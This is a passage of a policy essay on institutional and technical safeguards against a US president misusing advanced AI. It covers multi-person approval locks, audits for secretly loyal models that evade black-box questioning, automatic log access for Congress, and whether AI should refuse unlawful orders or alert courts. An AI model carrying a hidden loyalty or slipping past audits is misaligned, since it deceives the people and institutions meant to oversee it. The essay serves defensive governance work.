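Job protection is probably more useful below the top. *Slaughter* left open how far Congress can protect inferior officers, and one judge has since upheld such protection for a finance official. Congress could try to protect the people who approve training runs and control access. This would fit the finding that state revenue forecasts were most accurate when either the director or the staff, but not both, had secure jobs. Congress can also let judges appoint inferior officers, though the Congressional Research Service notes that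 after *Slaughter* it is uncertain whether a president could fire such people directly.

Requiring several approvers helps only if they are independent of one another. All four agency heads signed the Huston report, including the one who had objected in footnotes. In 2004 Bush renewed the surveillance program without the attorney general's signature, using a certificate from his own counsel instead. A technical lock would be harder to ignore. Forethought's options include requiring several people's permission before anyone can use a version of the AI without its safety guardrails, and having separate human teams control different stages of development even after AI could do all the work. A determined president could still order engineers to remove the lock, but the engineers and anyone reading the logs would know it was being removed.

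**Audits for hidden loyalties** are at an early stage. In the experiments reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), auditors who could only question a model rarely found its hidden loyalty unless they knew whom it served, while checks of the training data did better. Auditors therefore need the data and the development records, which belong to the people they are auditing. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) is more hopeful, arguing that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. One simple measure Forethought suggests is to store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that anyone with access can later check whether the model has changed.

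Who employs the auditors matters as much as how they audit. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programs for Congress, and the president can't fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. An AI audit team there would therefore be safer from a purge than any inspector general. But it would still need security clearances from the executive branch, and the office has often struggled to get information from intelligence agencies.

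If an AI must refuse unlawful orders, someone has to decide whose reading of the law it follows. For two years, one Justice Department lawyer's opinions gave the NSA's surveillance program its formal legal justification. In February 2025, Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law as controlling. An AI that accepted that order would refuse very little. Forethought therefore also suggests a rule that needs less interpretation. Fully autonomous weapons would never be allowed to fire on a country's own citizens, and only human soldiers would be allowed to deal with an uprising.

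The rule would last only as long as nobody retrained the system. A company that controls its model can refuse to retrain it, but a government with its own copy can do so without the company's consent, and the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic gives the Pentagon a reason to want such copies. Publishing the rules the AI should follow, at least in redacted form, would make a secret change harder. Davidson's figure of one tenth also matters for what the rules should require. An AI that merely stands aside during a coup has obeyed the law and still helped the plotter, so at least some systems should alert Congress and the courts.

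**Access for Congress and the courts** has failed when it depended on the executive branch's honesty. Reagan told his CIA director not to notify Congress of the arms sales to Iran, and the FBI left important facts out of its applications to the surveillance court. Automatic access would be better. Congress could require that records of who used the system, and for what, go directly to committee staff of both parties as they are created. A president could cut the connection only by breaking the law, and the committees would notice within hours. The staff would also need AI of similar ability to understand the records. The system could be built to require a judge's approval before it searches Americans' communications, in addition to the legal requirement.

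Using several suppliers protects the government against a secret loyalty in any one company's system, but only if the companies don't all rely on the same underlying AI. A flaw or hidden loyalty in a shared AI would reach every product. Forethought also hopes that contracts will restrain officials, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms alone, but it can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. Having many suppliers can therefore make it easier for a president to find one that won't refuse him, unless the law sets the same limits for all of them.
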